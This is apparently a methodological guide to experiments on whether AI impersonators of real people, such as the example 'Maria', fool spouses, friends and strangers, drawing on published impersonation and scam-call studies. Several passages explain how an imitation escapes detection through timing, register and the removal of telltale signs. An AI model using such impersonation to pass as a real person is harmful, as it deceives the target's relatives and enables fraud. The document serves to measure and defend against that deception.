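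Consent is one possible legal basis for using people's messages. A public university may be able to rely on its public research task instead, but it still has ethical reasons to ask for consent. Messages about health, sex, religion or politics need an additional justification, such as explicit consent or a specific research provision in EU or national law. Replacing names with codes counts as a safeguard, but the messages usually remain personal data for anyone who can still work out who wrote them. If an employer runs the test, employees' consent is a weak basis because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse.

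Researchers must normally inform people whose data they obtain from someone else. They can skip this if it is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided they protect the data in other ways. This exception could cover hundreds of people who each exchanged three messages with the person being impersonated on a dating app, but it would hardly cover that person's sister. It doesn't apply to the judges, because the researchers collect their data directly. Researchers must tell judges at the start who is collecting their data and why. They can accurately describe the project as "a study of how people recognise each other in chat" without mentioning the AI, but giving a false purpose would be hard to defend.

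The EU's AI Act has separately required disclosure since August 2, 2026. Providers of AI systems meant to interact directly with people must design them to reveal that they are AI, unless this is obvious. The disclosure must come by the first interaction, so a debriefing at the end of the session would be too late.

However, the Act doesn't apply to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. An impersonator built for one study and then destroyed should qualify for this exception. A company that secretly tests a commercial messaging assistant on its customers can't count on it. It's less clear whether the exception covers a laboratory that connects an ordinary commercial assistant to Maria's messages, so its researchers should get legal advice before they hide the AI.

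The Act also requires anyone who uses AI to make realistic fake audio, images or video of existing people, including cloned voices, to disclose it. This duty doesn't cover private chat messages. Even where the research exception removes both duties, the GDPR still applies to the judges, the target and everyone in her archive.

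## Which texts and conversations make a fair comparison?

In a fair comparison, judges can tell genuine messages from imitations only by how well each text fits the target. If the genuine messages differ in some other way, a stranger may pick them out without knowing anything about Maria. Even her husband may mistake genuine messages for imitations if they are unusual for her.

### Surface tells

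Dennett wrote "Dave" and "Jerry" where the model mostly wrote "Chalmers" and "Fodor", which probably helped the experts get their two best scores. A judge could use this clue without having read any Dennett, because first names suggest that the writer knows the two men. The model probably picked up the surnames from Dennett's formal writing, since only 254 of the 1,828 pieces of text that Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained it on came from interviews.

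The researchers did remove other tells. They changed curly quotation marks to straight ones, single marks to double ones, and every dash to the same kind. Dennett's answers ran from 40 to 122 words, so the researchers discarded any model answer more than five words shorter than his and cut longer ones at the first full stop after that point. This rule set a minimum length but no firm maximum, and the model's answers averaged 81 words, compared with about 75 for Dennett's.

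Matching punctuation makes sense for a philosopher's paragraphs but can ruin a test with chat messages. In the all-human games run by Wellyanto and colleagues, one player used punctuation and capital letters as a sign of identity, and another relied on writing a little more formally and avoiding shorthand. If Maria never uses capitals, a tester who adds them removes a habit her friends know. It is safer to standardise only what software or the test procedure adds, so that the target's own choices remain.

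"Dave" is a harder case because it is a real habit of Dennett's that also helps people who know nothing about him. A tester can look for such clues by showing the texts to a few strangers who have no profile of the target. If the strangers pick out the genuine texts more often than chance, they are using something other than knowledge of the target. The tester can then replace the questions that produced those texts before the real judges see them.

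Timing can also reveal the AI in live chats. Shi and colleagues based the AI's delays on how fast each target typed and added random pauses. Wellyanto and colleagues had their system wait at least ten seconds, then display its reply at 40 words per minute, so a reply took about 25 seconds. Human players took a median of 26 seconds, but their average was 35 seconds because they sometimes paused for much longer. A judge looking for a machine might notice that the system's timing hardly varied. A tester could avoid this problem by drawing each delay at random from the target's own recorded delays, including the long ones.

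### Genuine texts that mislead

Only 5 of the 25 experts chose Dennett's real answer about robots with beliefs, and his real answer about free will also misled many of them. He replied that the questioner was already showing free will by asking for reasons, and 8 experts chose this. Another 11 chose a model answer that began by distinguishing different types of freedom. This is a standard point among compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if physical causes determine everything we do. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, so the model's answer was what experts expected from someone with his views.

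The experts scored 51% across all ten questions. Their score falls to 44% without the two questions about Chalmers and Fodor, and rises to 57% without the two about robots and free will. Removing either pair therefore changes their score by more than the three points that separated them from the blog readers.

Deleting every answer that surprises people would make Maria seem more predictable than she is. A tester can instead ask her more questions over several days, so that one odd answer counts for less. Maria can also reread her answers before the test and mark any that seem unlike her. The tester can then report the results with and without those answers, which is more honest than removing them after seeing who got them wrong.

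A target can also write differently than usual in a live chat. When the lead author had to answer two friends at once in the rounds against his AI impersonator, he sent about 12 messages per game, compared with about 23 for targets in the all-human games. Everyone wrote less in the AI study, so the double workload explains only part of the difference. But a friend who expected him to be talkative may have had reason to doubt that the messages were his. Targets should have one conversation at a time, even if this doubles the length of the session.

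### The odd one out

In the Dennett study, judges saw one human answer alongside four from the same model. On the robot question, three of the model's four answers began with "I think", while Dennett ended his with a joke about having a baby. The online participants chose his answer 38% of the time, while the experts chose it 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. The online participants may have picked the answer that stood out, while the experts may have looked for the view they associated with Dennett.

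Their overall score was only 24%, so standing out can't have helped much on most questions. But it could matter more with other models and targets. Guo and colleagues built all five of their imitations on the same underlying model, and in one published set of replies, two of the five end with "What about you?" A judge who notices such a pattern can rule out several candidates without knowing the target.

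Adding genuine replies from other people makes it harder for judges to pick the right person just by spotting AI. Suppose judges see Maria's reply, two imitations of her, and replies from two other warehouse managers of about her age. A judge who is perfect at spotting AI but knows nothing about Maria can rule out the imitations, but then has to guess among three people and will be right a third of the time. Her husband can do better only if he recognises which reply is hers. Researchers can also distinguish judges who mistake another manager for Maria from those who mistake the AI for her.

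### How votes split among several imitations

With many candidates, the genuine reply can be chosen most often even though most judges pick an imitation. Suppose Maria's friends choose among her reply and five imitations. If her reply gets 25% of the choices and each imitation gets 15%, hers is the most popular, but her friends still pick an imitation 75% of the time.

Guo and colleagues report a share of this kind, the selection rate, which is the number of times judges ranked a reply first divided by all first places. They treat a lower selection rate than the real person's as a sign that an imitation still falls short. That is reasonable for comparing one imitation with the real person, but a reader could take the real person's higher rate to mean that friends usually recognised them.

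The lead also depends on how many similar imitations the tester includes. Suppose judges who see Maria's reply and one imitation choose hers 40% of the time. The tester then replaces the imitation with three versions that judges can't tell apart, and these split its 60% of the votes evenly. Maria's reply now leads each version by 40% to 20%, although the judges are no better at recognising her.

The tester can avoid this by comparing the target with each imitation separately. If judges rank all the replies, as they did for Guo and colleagues, the tester can count how often they placed Maria's above each of the others. The researchers compared their systems with one another this way. In 69% of comparisons, for example, judges ranked a fine-tuned system that could also look up old messages above one that could only look them up.

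In the example with six candidates, Maria's 25% implies a d′ of about 0.35 under the simple theory's assumptions. The same friends would pick her about 60% of the time if they saw her reply beside a single imitation. The 60% figure is easier to understand than a 25% share that is the largest of six.

### Speech compared with prose

The real answers in Herbold and colleagues' study were transcripts of live speech, while the model wrote prose. The researchers checked that each real answer made sense by itself and didn't refer to what another panellist had said. They asked the model for about 200 words in a conversational tone. In describing their method, they don't mention removing hesitations, repetitions or false starts from the transcripts, or matching the lengths of the answers.

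When judges saw one answer at a time, the imitations outscored the real answers by almost twice as much on coherence (*d* = 1.25) and relevance (1.23) as on authenticity. Herbold and colleagues attribute the real answers' lower coherence to the pressure of speaking on national television, and five participants commented that the speakers had no time to prepare. Judges may therefore have preferred the imitations partly because they were written prose rather than transcribed speech. This comparison doesn't show how the model would have done against answers the panellists had written with time to prepare.

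The mismatch probably helped the model because judges believed that all the answers were real, and a polished answer then looks like the work of a good speaker. If judges know that some answers come from an AI, polish can count against an answer. Seven participants did comment that the coherence had made them suspicious. An automatic detector sorted real answers from imitations with 89% accuracy, so judges who knew to look for clues could have found them.

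Judges who know the person may also react differently from strangers. Someone who has often watched a panellist ramble may find a rambling transcript convincing, while a stranger sees only a poor answer. The safest course is to keep to one medium. If Maria types her answers, the impersonator should imitate typed messages, and the tester shouldn't mix in transcripts of her voice notes. If only speech is available, the tester can ask an editor to tidy the transcripts by fixed rules and publish a before-and-after example.

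### New questions and no hand-picking

Testers can prevent several of these faults by putting the same new question to the target and the impersonator. Guo and colleagues did this, as did Schwitzgebel and colleagues, who criticise an earlier experiment partly because its human and machine texts were not responses to the same inputs. In that experiment, scientists tried to tell ChatGPT's research abstracts from real ones. When the inputs differ, judges may mistake a difference in subject for a difference in authorship.

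New answers also keep judges from recognising old ones. If a tester takes a message from Maria's archive, Ruth may remember receiving it. But a new answer can still contain familiar material. Schwitzgebel and colleagues looked for runs of six or more words that the model's answers shared with its training texts. They found 21, most of them stock phrases such as "to fall into the trap of". The longest match in Dennett's own answers was nine words, from the title of a famous paper about frogs' eyes that he had mentioned in 13 earlier works. A devoted reader might have recognised him by it, which would be fair because he does repeat himself in his writing.

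Some new questions are unfair because the answers depend on recent events. Guo and colleagues, for example, asked about recent news. If Maria mentions yesterday's rail strike and the model can't look up the news, even a stranger can tell which answer is hers. The tester can give the model access to the news or leave such questions out.

The tester must also decide which of the model's answers to use. If each answer has a 20% chance of fooling a judge and the tester generates five, the chance that at least one would fool the judge is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the tester can recognise a convincing answer and picks it, the result reflects the tester's judgement as well as the model's ability. Schwitzgebel and colleagues avoided this by never selecting for quality. They rejected one answer for describing Dennett in the third person and another as potentially offensive, and all other rejections were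 for length. Even these neutral rules excluded many answers. For two of Dennett's longer answers, they had to generate 38 replies to get eight usable ones.

If privacy rules let targets block the AI's replies, as in the study by Shi and colleagues, the targets may remove the AI's worst mistakes or its best details. A tester who allows this should record how many replies the targets blocked and why.

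A fraudster who has all evening to write one email can generate twenty drafts and send the best. A tester studying this threat should let a person hand-pick the best draft and report the result separately from the model's performance without that help.

### May judges ask about shared memories?

Wellyanto and colleagues set a topic for each round and banned unrelated personal questions, such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" They did this because one such question can end the game before anyone has shown how the target talks.

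They ran trials to find a suitable topic. In an early one, 29 people planned a break-in at Area 51, the secretive American military base, while hiding their own identities and guessing everyone else's. Players found it tiring to do both, and not everyone could relate to the scenario. A second trial with 30 people separated the two roles and used simpler emergencies, such as the elephant on the skyscraper, which reliably got people talking. These topics are fair in the sense that nobody has an advantage from prior experience.

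But the ban doesn't affect a stranger, who has no shared memories to ask about, while it stops a husband from using much of what distinguishes him from a stranger. This makes the groups look more alike. The ban also can't keep personal knowledge out entirely, as when the friend recognised the author by his mention of New Orleans.

Shi and colleagues put fewer limits on their judges. One of their general topics was why shopping carts have one squeaky wheel, and one of their personal topics was why someone switched college majors. They asked judges to discuss the topic naturally but didn't stop them from setting traps. As the researchers acknowledge, a judge could bring personal matters into a general topic, so the two kinds of topic only roughly separate style from knowledge.

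The table shows how far each system scored below the real person on the seven-point scale of how human the partner seemed. Every system except the one in the last row could look up memories of the target.

| System | Gap on general topics | Gap on personal topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2.06 | 3.23 |
| o1, prompted | 2.62 | 2.64 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 1.60 | 1.99 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 1.31 | 2.52 |
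| Llama, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 1.58 | 0.94 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all usable messages | 1.20 | 0.88 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on all usable messages, no memories | 0.91 | 1.55 |

Personal topics widened the gap for some systems and narrowed it for others. GPT-4o and the Llama model with 500 examples had memories but still didn't do well on personal topics. Memories could even hurt on general topics, because models sometimes forced in remembered details that didn't belong. The uncertainty on most of these gaps is around 0.3 points, so small differences mean little. But testing only personal topics would rank some of these systems differently from testing only general ones. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with single replies. Fine-tuning helped most with small talk, while looking up old messages helped more with opinions and preferences.

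The effect on the gap between familiarity groups can be much larger. Suppose that under a ban on personal questions, Maria's husband is right 65% of the time, her colleague Tom 60% and a stranger 55%. The tester then lifts the ban, and her husband and Tom each ask one question about a memory they share with Maria. They catch the impersonator if it answers wrongly, but are otherwise no better off than before.

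| Rule | Husband | Tom | Stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personal questions | 65% | 60% | 55% |
| Questions allowed; the AI can answer 20% of the husband's and 70% of Tom's | 93% | 72% | 55% |
| Questions allowed; the AI can answer 90% of both | 69% | 64% | 55% |

In the second row, the husband's score is 80% + 20% × 65% = 93%. His lead over the stranger grows from 10 points to 38, and his lead over Tom from 5 points to 21. Couples talk about many things they never write down, so the husband's questions are harder for an AI built from messages. In the last row, the AI has a fuller record of Maria's life, and most of the husband's advantage disappears. The judges are the same people in every row, so the size of the gap depends on the archive the AI was built from as well as on how well the judges know her.

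Assuming that the real Maria always remembers makes the husband's task in the example easier. If she has forgotten what he gave her for her birthday, he may reject her too. The tester therefore has to count how often judges who ask such questions accept the real person, as well as how often they catch the AI.

Some evidence also suggests that lifting the ban on personal questions won't be enough. In the study by Shi and colleagues, judges' closeness to the person didn't predict their accuracy, even though they could ask whatever they liked. But the chats lasted only three minutes, and half of the topics steered people towards subjects like pizza toppings. Judges may need more time, and perhaps a reminder that personal questions are allowed, before they use what they know about the person.

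Free questioning should still provide the main result for close judges. A husband who doubts a message from his wife can ask her anything, and a test that forbids this can't show how hard he is to fool. The version with a set topic serves the narrower purpose of testing whether the impersonator talks like Maria when judges can't use facts to decide.

A tester can get both results from one session. The judge chats about a set topic for ten minutes and gives a verdict, then asks anything for another ten and gives a second verdict. The second verdict will partly reflect the first because people don't like to change their minds, so a tester with enough judges could give each judge only one version. Afterwards, Maria can mark which questions the AI could have answered from her archive and which concerned things she never wrote down. This would show whether her husband recognized the AI because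 it imitated her poorly or because her archive lacked the information it needed.

### Writing to a husband and writing to a manager

People write in different styles, which linguists call *registers*, for different readers and situations. Maria might text her husband "milk pls x" and write to her manager, "Hi Karen, could you confirm the Leeds delivery by three?" If the tester shows her husband the message to Karen, he may decide that Maria didn't write it because he has never seen her write like that. His score would then be low because of the text the tester chose.

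An impersonator can also use the wrong register for the person it is writing to. Almost two-thirds of the messages in Wellyanto and colleagues' archive came from Facebook Messenger, where the author mostly wrote to friends and coworkers. Only 5% came from WhatsApp, which he used mainly with family. The judges were his friends and colleagues, so the AI had plenty of suitable examples. His mother might have detected the AI more easily, because it could have written to her the way he writes to a college friend. The system chose old messages by their similarity to the current conversation, and the researchers suggest that future systems also consider the relationship between the two people.

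Small habits can also belong to one register. The author uses the Indonesian slang "ok2". The AI reproduced it as if it were a typo until the researchers explained the term in the AI's instructions. A friend who speaks Indonesian would understand it, but a colleague who has never seen him use it might think the AI had made a mistake.

Each familiarity group therefore needs text in the register it knows, but this conflicts with the matched-control design from the voice studies, in which every group judges the same material. If the husband sees messages about milk and Tom sees messages about deliveries, their scores may differ only because one set was easier to imitate.

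Strangers can solve this problem by judging both sets of messages. Suppose Maria's husband judges 80% of the messages written for him correctly, and Tom judges 75% of the work messages correctly. If strangers score 60% on the messages to her husband and 70% on the work messages, then the work messages were easier to judge, and knowing Maria adds 20 points for her husband but only 5 for Tom. When percentages are near 0 or 100, the tester should compare d′ instead, because a five-point improvement is harder to achieve there.

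The tester can collect both sets without using Maria's private messages. She answers each question twice, once as if her husband had asked and once as if Tom had, and the impersonator does the same. "What did you do this weekend?" works for both readers, while a question about the mortgage does not. Maria also has to agree to let strangers read what she writes to her husband, and she may hold back if she knows they will. In live chats, she can write to each judge directly and will probably choose the right register naturally. The tester needs to tell the impersonator who it is talking to, because the real Maria would know.

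## What changes when judges know that a test is under way?

Maria's husband doesn't normally wonder whether she wrote the message asking him to buy milk. If a tester tells him that a machine may be imitating her, he will probably read more closely, expect far more fakes than he meets in daily life, and answer "fake" more readily. The same imitation can therefore have very different pass rates with *warned judges*, who know that an impersonator may be present, and *unwarned judges*, who don't.

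### Belief as the default

According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory (2014), people passively presume that others are being honest. They don't consider that they might be deceived until something prompts them to, such as a strange request. Levine argues in IAI's *When to believe lies* that checking every piece of incoming information would be an unthinkable burden.

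An unwarned person should therefore judge honest messages correctly but miss nearly every lie. Levine points out in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* (2021) that asking people to rate someone's honesty already makes them think about deception. His favourite example of people who haven't been prompted this way is participants in a study where a research assistant poses as one of them. They almost never suspect the assistant, so their accuracy is near zero, compared with about 54% in conventional lie-detection experiments.

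Those participants usually have nothing to compare the impostor with, but Maria's husband can compare it with Maria, and a wrong nickname may be enough to make him suspicious. The theory predicts that he will believe an imitation until something makes him suspicious, but it doesn't predict how bad the imitation has to be to do that.

### Looking harder and leaning towards "fake"

In *When lovers become leery*, McCornack and Levine (1990) expected moderate suspicion to make people better at detecting a partner's lies. They tested 107 unmarried couples and reported that it helped substantially under certain conditions. Levine later interpreted these results differently, arguing that suspicion makes people better at catching lies but worse at recognising the truth, and that the gains and losses average out. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes a similar pattern among people who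 differ in how trusting they are, where trust affects which mistakes they make but not how many.

If the same is true of impersonation, a warning mainly changes response bias, so the pass rate falls and judges also accept a smaller share of Maria's real messages.

Researchers disagree about whether suspicion can also make people less accurate overall. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier studies and found that suspicion consistently makes people less inclined to believe others but has mixed effects on accuracy. In their own experiments, participants whom they had made distrustful rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars. The researchers attributed this partly to false beliefs about how liars behave.

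Levine doubts this explanation, because signs such as blinking reveal almost nothing about whether someone is lying. Relying on them should push accuracy towards chance, not far below it. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, maintain that distrust made their participants worse at judging both truths and lies. Both sides agree that distrust makes people worse at recognising honest messages, which is the effect that applies to the real Maria.

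Looking harder can also raise sensitivity, but only if judges know enough to recognise what they find. Levine expects careful thought to help when people can compare what someone says with facts they already know. A stranger who reads Maria's message three times still can't tell whether she has a brother, but her husband can once he has a reason to think about it. A warning should therefore help him more than the stranger, and familiarity groups may differ much more in a warned test than in an unwarned one. None of the impersonation studies described so far tested this.

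### How many fakes does the judge expect?

*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested AI alerts during simulated scam calls. Participants read that the material "may be either a phone scam attempt or a legitimate notice" from a prosecutor's office. This wording is neutral, but it leaves out how common the scams are. Some participants may assume that half the calls are fake, far more than they would expect when their own phone rings.

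The adaptive lie detector account, a rival to truth-default theory, makes this expectation central. Levine and Street, in *Lie–truth judgments*, explain that it treats people as Bayesian reasoners who combine the evidence with their existing beliefs about how common lies are. If the evidence is weak, they rely on the fact that most people are honest. Under truth-default theory, an unwarned husband doesn't make this calculation. The two theories still predict much of the same behaviour.

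The share of fakes a judge expects can matter a lot. Suppose Maria's husband has a d′ of 1.5 and sets his cut-off to get as many answers right as possible, given the share he expects.

| Share of fakes he expects | Genuine messages accepted | Imitations accepted (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 76% |
| 1 in 2 | 77% | 23% |

The judge is equally good at telling Maria from the machine in both rows, but the pass rate is more than three times as high in the first. If he expected one fake in every thousand messages, he would accept nearly all of them, including the imitations. Even a judge who reasons perfectly would do this, because being more suspicious would mean rejecting many genuine messages for each imitation he caught.

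A tester should give all judges the same accurate figure for the share of partners who are fake. It is also best to toss a coin for each partner to decide whether that partner is real. If judges know that exactly five of ten partners are fake, they can count the fakes they have already identified and work out how many are left.

### What suspicion costs the real person

Judges in the study by Shi and colleagues rejected the genuine person, someone they knew, in 29% of chats.

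Across all the systems tested, 733 of the 1,018 chats, or 72%, were with an AI. A judge who always answered "AI" would therefore have been right 72% of the time, while the judges' actual accuracy works out at about 71%. The judges weren't doing this, though, because they accepted real people far more often than machines.

In the published figures, the judges accepted about 29% of the AI partners and 71% of the real people as human, across all the systems. Their response bias was almost exactly zero, meaning they favoured neither "human" nor "AI". In daily life, by contrast, people trust so readily that they hardly ever accuse a friend of being a machine. A judge with the same sensitivity (d′ of about 1.1) who stops giving friends the benefit of the doubt will mistake many of them for AI.

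The 29% can't all be attributed to the warning, though. The chats lasted three minutes and covered assigned topics, so some people may not have sounded like themselves. The study also had no unwarned group, so it didn't measure how often judges would have doubted their friends without being asked.

Some people may also be unusually hard to believe. Levine describes honest people whose awkward manner makes almost everyone think they are lying, and smooth liars whom almost everyone believes. He warns that results can vary widely when a study includes only a few such people. Shi and colleagues had 12 targets, so one or two who text stiffly could have noticeably raised the rejection rate. A tester should report how often judges rejected each target, as well as the average.

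### Do judges learn from being told the answer?

Shi and colleagues revealed the answer after each of a judge's roughly nine chats, so judges had several chances to learn what the machines sounded like. But they found no statistically significant effect of round number on accuracy or on how human the partners seemed.

Each system appeared equally often in each position, so harder opponents in the later rounds can't explain why accuracy didn't improve. But the systems had different telltale signs, so what judges learned about one may not have helped with the next. Tiredness could also have offset some learning, although staff watched for it.

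The researchers also found no sign that judges became more suspicious as they discovered how many partners were machines. If they had, their average rating of how human the partners seemed should have fallen over the rounds. No fall was detected, but the test may have missed a small one.

Practice before a test may not help much either. Nautilus' *Is that really your boss on the phone* reports an experiment in which Kimberly Mai and colleagues asked 529 people to tell real voices from AI-generated ones. The listeners knew that some voices were fake, but they still mistook the fakes for real voices about 27% of the time. Hearing examples of fake voices beforehand helped only slightly.

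These results don't rule out learning in a longer test with a single impersonator. Maria's husband might notice in the second chat that the machine always greets him the same way. Withholding the answers until the end is therefore safer, unless the tester wants to study learning. In that case, the tester can give feedback to half of the judges and compare the two halves, to see whether judges who know they have caught the impersonator once find it easier to catch again.

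### How much have testers concealed?

Shi and colleagues concealed very little. Their judges knew the purpose of the study and that any partner might be an AI.

Wellyanto and colleagues told the author's friends that one player was an impersonator, but not that this player might be a machine. The friends were looking for someone who wrote unlike the author, and they may have mistaken a chatbot's habits for a friend's poor imitation. In the rounds where neither player was the author, they still had to choose one of the two, even if they doubted both.

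Six of the 20 friends told the researchers at the end that they had suspected an AI, but this isn't a detection rate. The researchers' question suggested the idea, and it covered the whole session, so a friend could have been thinking of the wrong player. The study also had no comparison group that played only with humans. Some people in such a group would probably also have said they suspected an AI, especially after ten minutes of odd messages about an elephant on a skyscraper. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

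The researchers base their claim that the system passed as human on the 14 friends who reported no suspicion. This is reasonable evidence, because the question gave everyone an easy chance to say they had noticed. But those friends believed they were in a game between people, and it isn't clear how many would have missed the AI if they had known one might be involved.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), a study listed by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, came closer to a real fraud. It involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. In each pair, one person volunteered their voice for cloning, and the other received a simulated scam call in that voice, which appeared to come from the volunteer's number. The researchers then looked for common themes in the participants' accounts of the experience.

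They concluded that the familiar voice and trusted number were highly effective at persuading recipients to do what the caller asked. Both members of the pairs thought the scam would work particularly well in a family emergency, such as a car accident or a grandchild's arrest. The only immediate defence they saw was for families and friends to agree on a secret codeword.

The study's published summary omits how many recipients complied, so it provides no pass rate. It also omits what they knew before the call, so it isn't clear whether they should count as unwarned. Every call combined the cloned voice with a relative's phone number, which might have been enough to persuade some people even if the clone was mediocre.

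Telephone researchers have also called people who didn't know the call was part of a study. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues (2019) ran ten phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university during one working week. Faking the caller's number significantly affected whether people revealed their Social Security number. The callers weren't imitating anyone the recipients knew, so recognizing a familiar person played no part in this result.

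Science News Explores' *Want your own AI double?* describes how the journalist Evan Ratliff cloned his voice and personality for a podcast and had the clone call his family, friends and colleagues. The clone amused some of them but more often frustrated or annoyed them. One colleague told it, "This is mildly terrifying." His children weren't bothered and wanted to know when they could have their own AI. These reactions show that people can notice something is wrong even when the voice is familiar, but the article doesn't report how many people believed they were talking to Ratliff.

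### Do warned tests understate the risk?

Wellyanto and colleagues argue that their test was harder for the AI than everyday life would be, because their judges were trying to catch an impersonator, whereas people normally assume that others are who they claim to be.

For routine messages, the pass rate in a warned test is probably far too low as an estimate of how often people would be fooled without a warning. If a machine writes to Maria's husband that she will be home at six, he has no reason to examine the message. Under truth-default theory, he would accept almost any message that didn't make him stop and think.

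The argument is weaker for requests that are suspicious in themselves. According to ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019), most recipients of the tax-related calls who answered a follow-up survey already knew that the US tax agency wouldn't call them this way. They could be suspicious without recognising a voice or being warned by a researcher. A request for hospital money could likewise make Maria's husband suspicious, though fear for his wife might stop him thinking it through.

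In real life, Maria's husband can also check by ringing her at work. Levine notes that people outside the laboratory detect lies much better when they can check facts and use what they already know. A test that keeps him in the chat window removes one of his best defences and may overstate the risk.

Relying on unwarned judges alone also has a drawback. If they accept a message because it came from Maria's number, or because they were cooking and barely read it, they aren't judging the imitation. A crude impersonator could then fool as many judges as an excellent one, and spouses could be no better than strangers at detecting it. Such a test measures attention and trust, which matter to a fraudster, but it can't show whether the machine writes like Maria.

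Compliance also doesn't prove belief. In the ASU Now report, people who had entered a Social Security sequence said that the company's caller ID had helped convince them, but most had remained suspicious. In an impersonation test, a husband might send £20 despite his doubts because he would rather lose the money than ignore his wife in an emergency. The tester should record what he did separately from whether he thought she had written to him.

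Tests in which judges are warned are better for measuring how well people can recognise an impersonator, while tests without a warning are better for measuring how often they do so unprompted. A bank deciding whether to warn its customers needs both results, because the difference between them indicates how much a warning could achieve.

### Measuring suspicion without creating it

Testing judges without warning them is difficult because asking whether the real person wrote a message suggests that someone else might have. If the tester asks this after each message, the judge has been warned by the second one. *SCRIPTMIND* asked listeners whether they believed an utterance was part of a scam call. That question works for warned participants, but it would prompt everyone else to look for a scam.

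Wellyanto and colleagues suggest a similar check for a commercial AI that writes on someone's behalf. The product could occasionally ask a friend of the user to guess whether the user or the AI had written a message, to detect when the imitation was getting worse. After the first question, the friend would know that the AI might be writing, so the answers would no longer show how well it passes unnoticed.

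A judge's behaviour during the chat provides evidence of suspicion without the tester having to ask any questions. The tester can record whether the judge asks about a shared memory, tries to ring Maria or stops replying. None of these proves suspicion, since the judge may have other reasons for doing them, but they happen before the tester has suggested that anything is wrong.

Once the chat has finished, the tester can ask increasingly direct questions:

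1. Did anything about the conversation seem unusual?
2. Did you doubt at any point that you were talking to Maria?
3. Might you have been talking to an AI?

The tester should save each answer before showing the next question. A judge who mentions a machine in answer to the first question gives much stronger evidence of suspicion than one who agrees when the third question suggests it.

All-human sessions show how many judges say they suspected an AI when there was none. Suppose 6 of 20 judges who chatted with the AI say they suspected one. If 5 of another 20 who chatted only with Maria say the same, the AI itself raised hardly any suspicion. If none of those 20 do, most of the six probably noticed something.

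### Testing the same judges before and after a warning

*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) is a precedent for testing with and without warnings. Blind and sighted people signed up for a study and gave their phone numbers. The researchers then cold-called them with one of two simulated scams and with no warning, a short warning or a contextual warning, and obtained consent for the call afterwards. Phone companies could still add their own "Scam Likely" label, so some people in the group without a warning could have received one anyway. A tester who uses ordinary phones or messaging apps should check for such labels.

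An impersonation test could use each judge in both conditions, as long as the unwarned part comes first:

1. The judge agrees to take part in a study with incomplete information, under the safeguards described earlier.
2. The judge has one ordinary conversation with "Maria", such as planning a birthday dinner. A coin toss decides whether the partner is Maria or the impersonator.
3. The tester records any attempts to check who is there, then asks the three questions about suspicion.
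4. The tester explains that some of the next partners will be an AI imitating Maria, and states how many to expect on average.
5. The judge has several more conversations and answers "real" or "fake" after each one, without learning the answers until the end.

The conversations with the real Maria in step 2 are the all-human control. With them, the tester can compare how often judges doubt the impersonator and how often they doubt Maria herself when nobody has mentioned AI. The tester then calculates d′ from the hit rate and false-alarm rate in the warned conversations. Strangers can follow the same procedure if the tester introduces their partner as Maria and gives them her short profile, so that they also have an identity to accept by default.

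This design uses scarce judges efficiently, but each judge provides only one unwarned conversation. Judges will also have had some practice by the time they are warned. If there are enough judges, the tester can warn some at the start and check whether their results in the warned part differ from those of the other judges.

Suppose AI impersonations of wives fool both husbands and strangers until the judges are warned that a test is under way, and then only the husbands can detect them. This would suggest that the husbands already knew enough to recognise the imitation but had no reason to look for it, so a reminder to check unusual requests might protect them. If the husbands still can't detect it after the warning, they will need some other protection, such as a codeword or calling their wives on a number they already have.

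## How much can a few close judges show?

A few close judges can show that an impersonator fails, but they can rarely show that it passes. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the author's friends chose him over the AI in 13 of 20 rounds (65%), with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 82%. At the low end of that range, friends would pick the AI more often than the author, and at the high end they would pick the author about four times out of five. The result therefore doesn't establish whether friends can tell the two apart.

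Twenty rounds are too few to settle the question. The friends would have had to be right at least 15 times to meet the usual standard (p below 0.05, counting surprisingly low scores as well as high ones). If their true success rate is 65%, they would do this in only about a quarter of such tests. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the test's *power*. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which a 20-round test reaches only if judges are right about 80% of the time.

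### How many rounds does each claim need?

Suppose for now that all rounds are independent, so that one result tells the tester nothing about the next. In a forced choice between two candidates, the number of rounds needed to show that judges beat chance is about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(r(1 − r))]² / (r − 0.5)²

Here r is the judges' true success rate, 1.96 comes from the 5% standard, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The tester needs about 85 rounds if judges are right 65% of the time, about 780 if they are right 55% of the time, and 10 if they are right 90% of the time.

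Very good judges therefore need only a few rounds to show that they do better than chance. If six husbands have one round each and all six pick their wives, p is 0.03, although the 95% confidence interval for their success rate runs from 54% to 100%.

Comparing two groups takes more rounds than comparing one group with chance, because the tester has to estimate two unknown rates instead of one. To distinguish strangers who are right 55% of the time from spouses who are right 70% of the time, the tester needs about 160 rounds per group, using the standard formula for two proportions in *Statistical primer*. The gap is 15 points, the same as the earlier gap between 65% and chance.

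Testing each group against chance separately doesn't avoid this. Suppose 15 of 20 husbands are right (p = 0.04) and 11 of 20 strangers are (p = 0.82). A direct comparison of the two groups gives p = 0.32, so these results don't establish that husbands are better judges than strangers, even though only the husbands do significantly better than chance.

Small samples also limit claims about degrees of closeness. Wellyanto and colleagues calculate that their 30 all-human rounds give 80% power only for correlations of 0.49 or stronger. They found a correlation of −0.27 between the impersonator's advantage in closeness and the interrogator's success, and detecting one that weak would take about 105 rounds.

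### Why a non-significant result is not a pass

Judges may be able to tell the AI from the person even if a test fails to show that they beat chance. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result.

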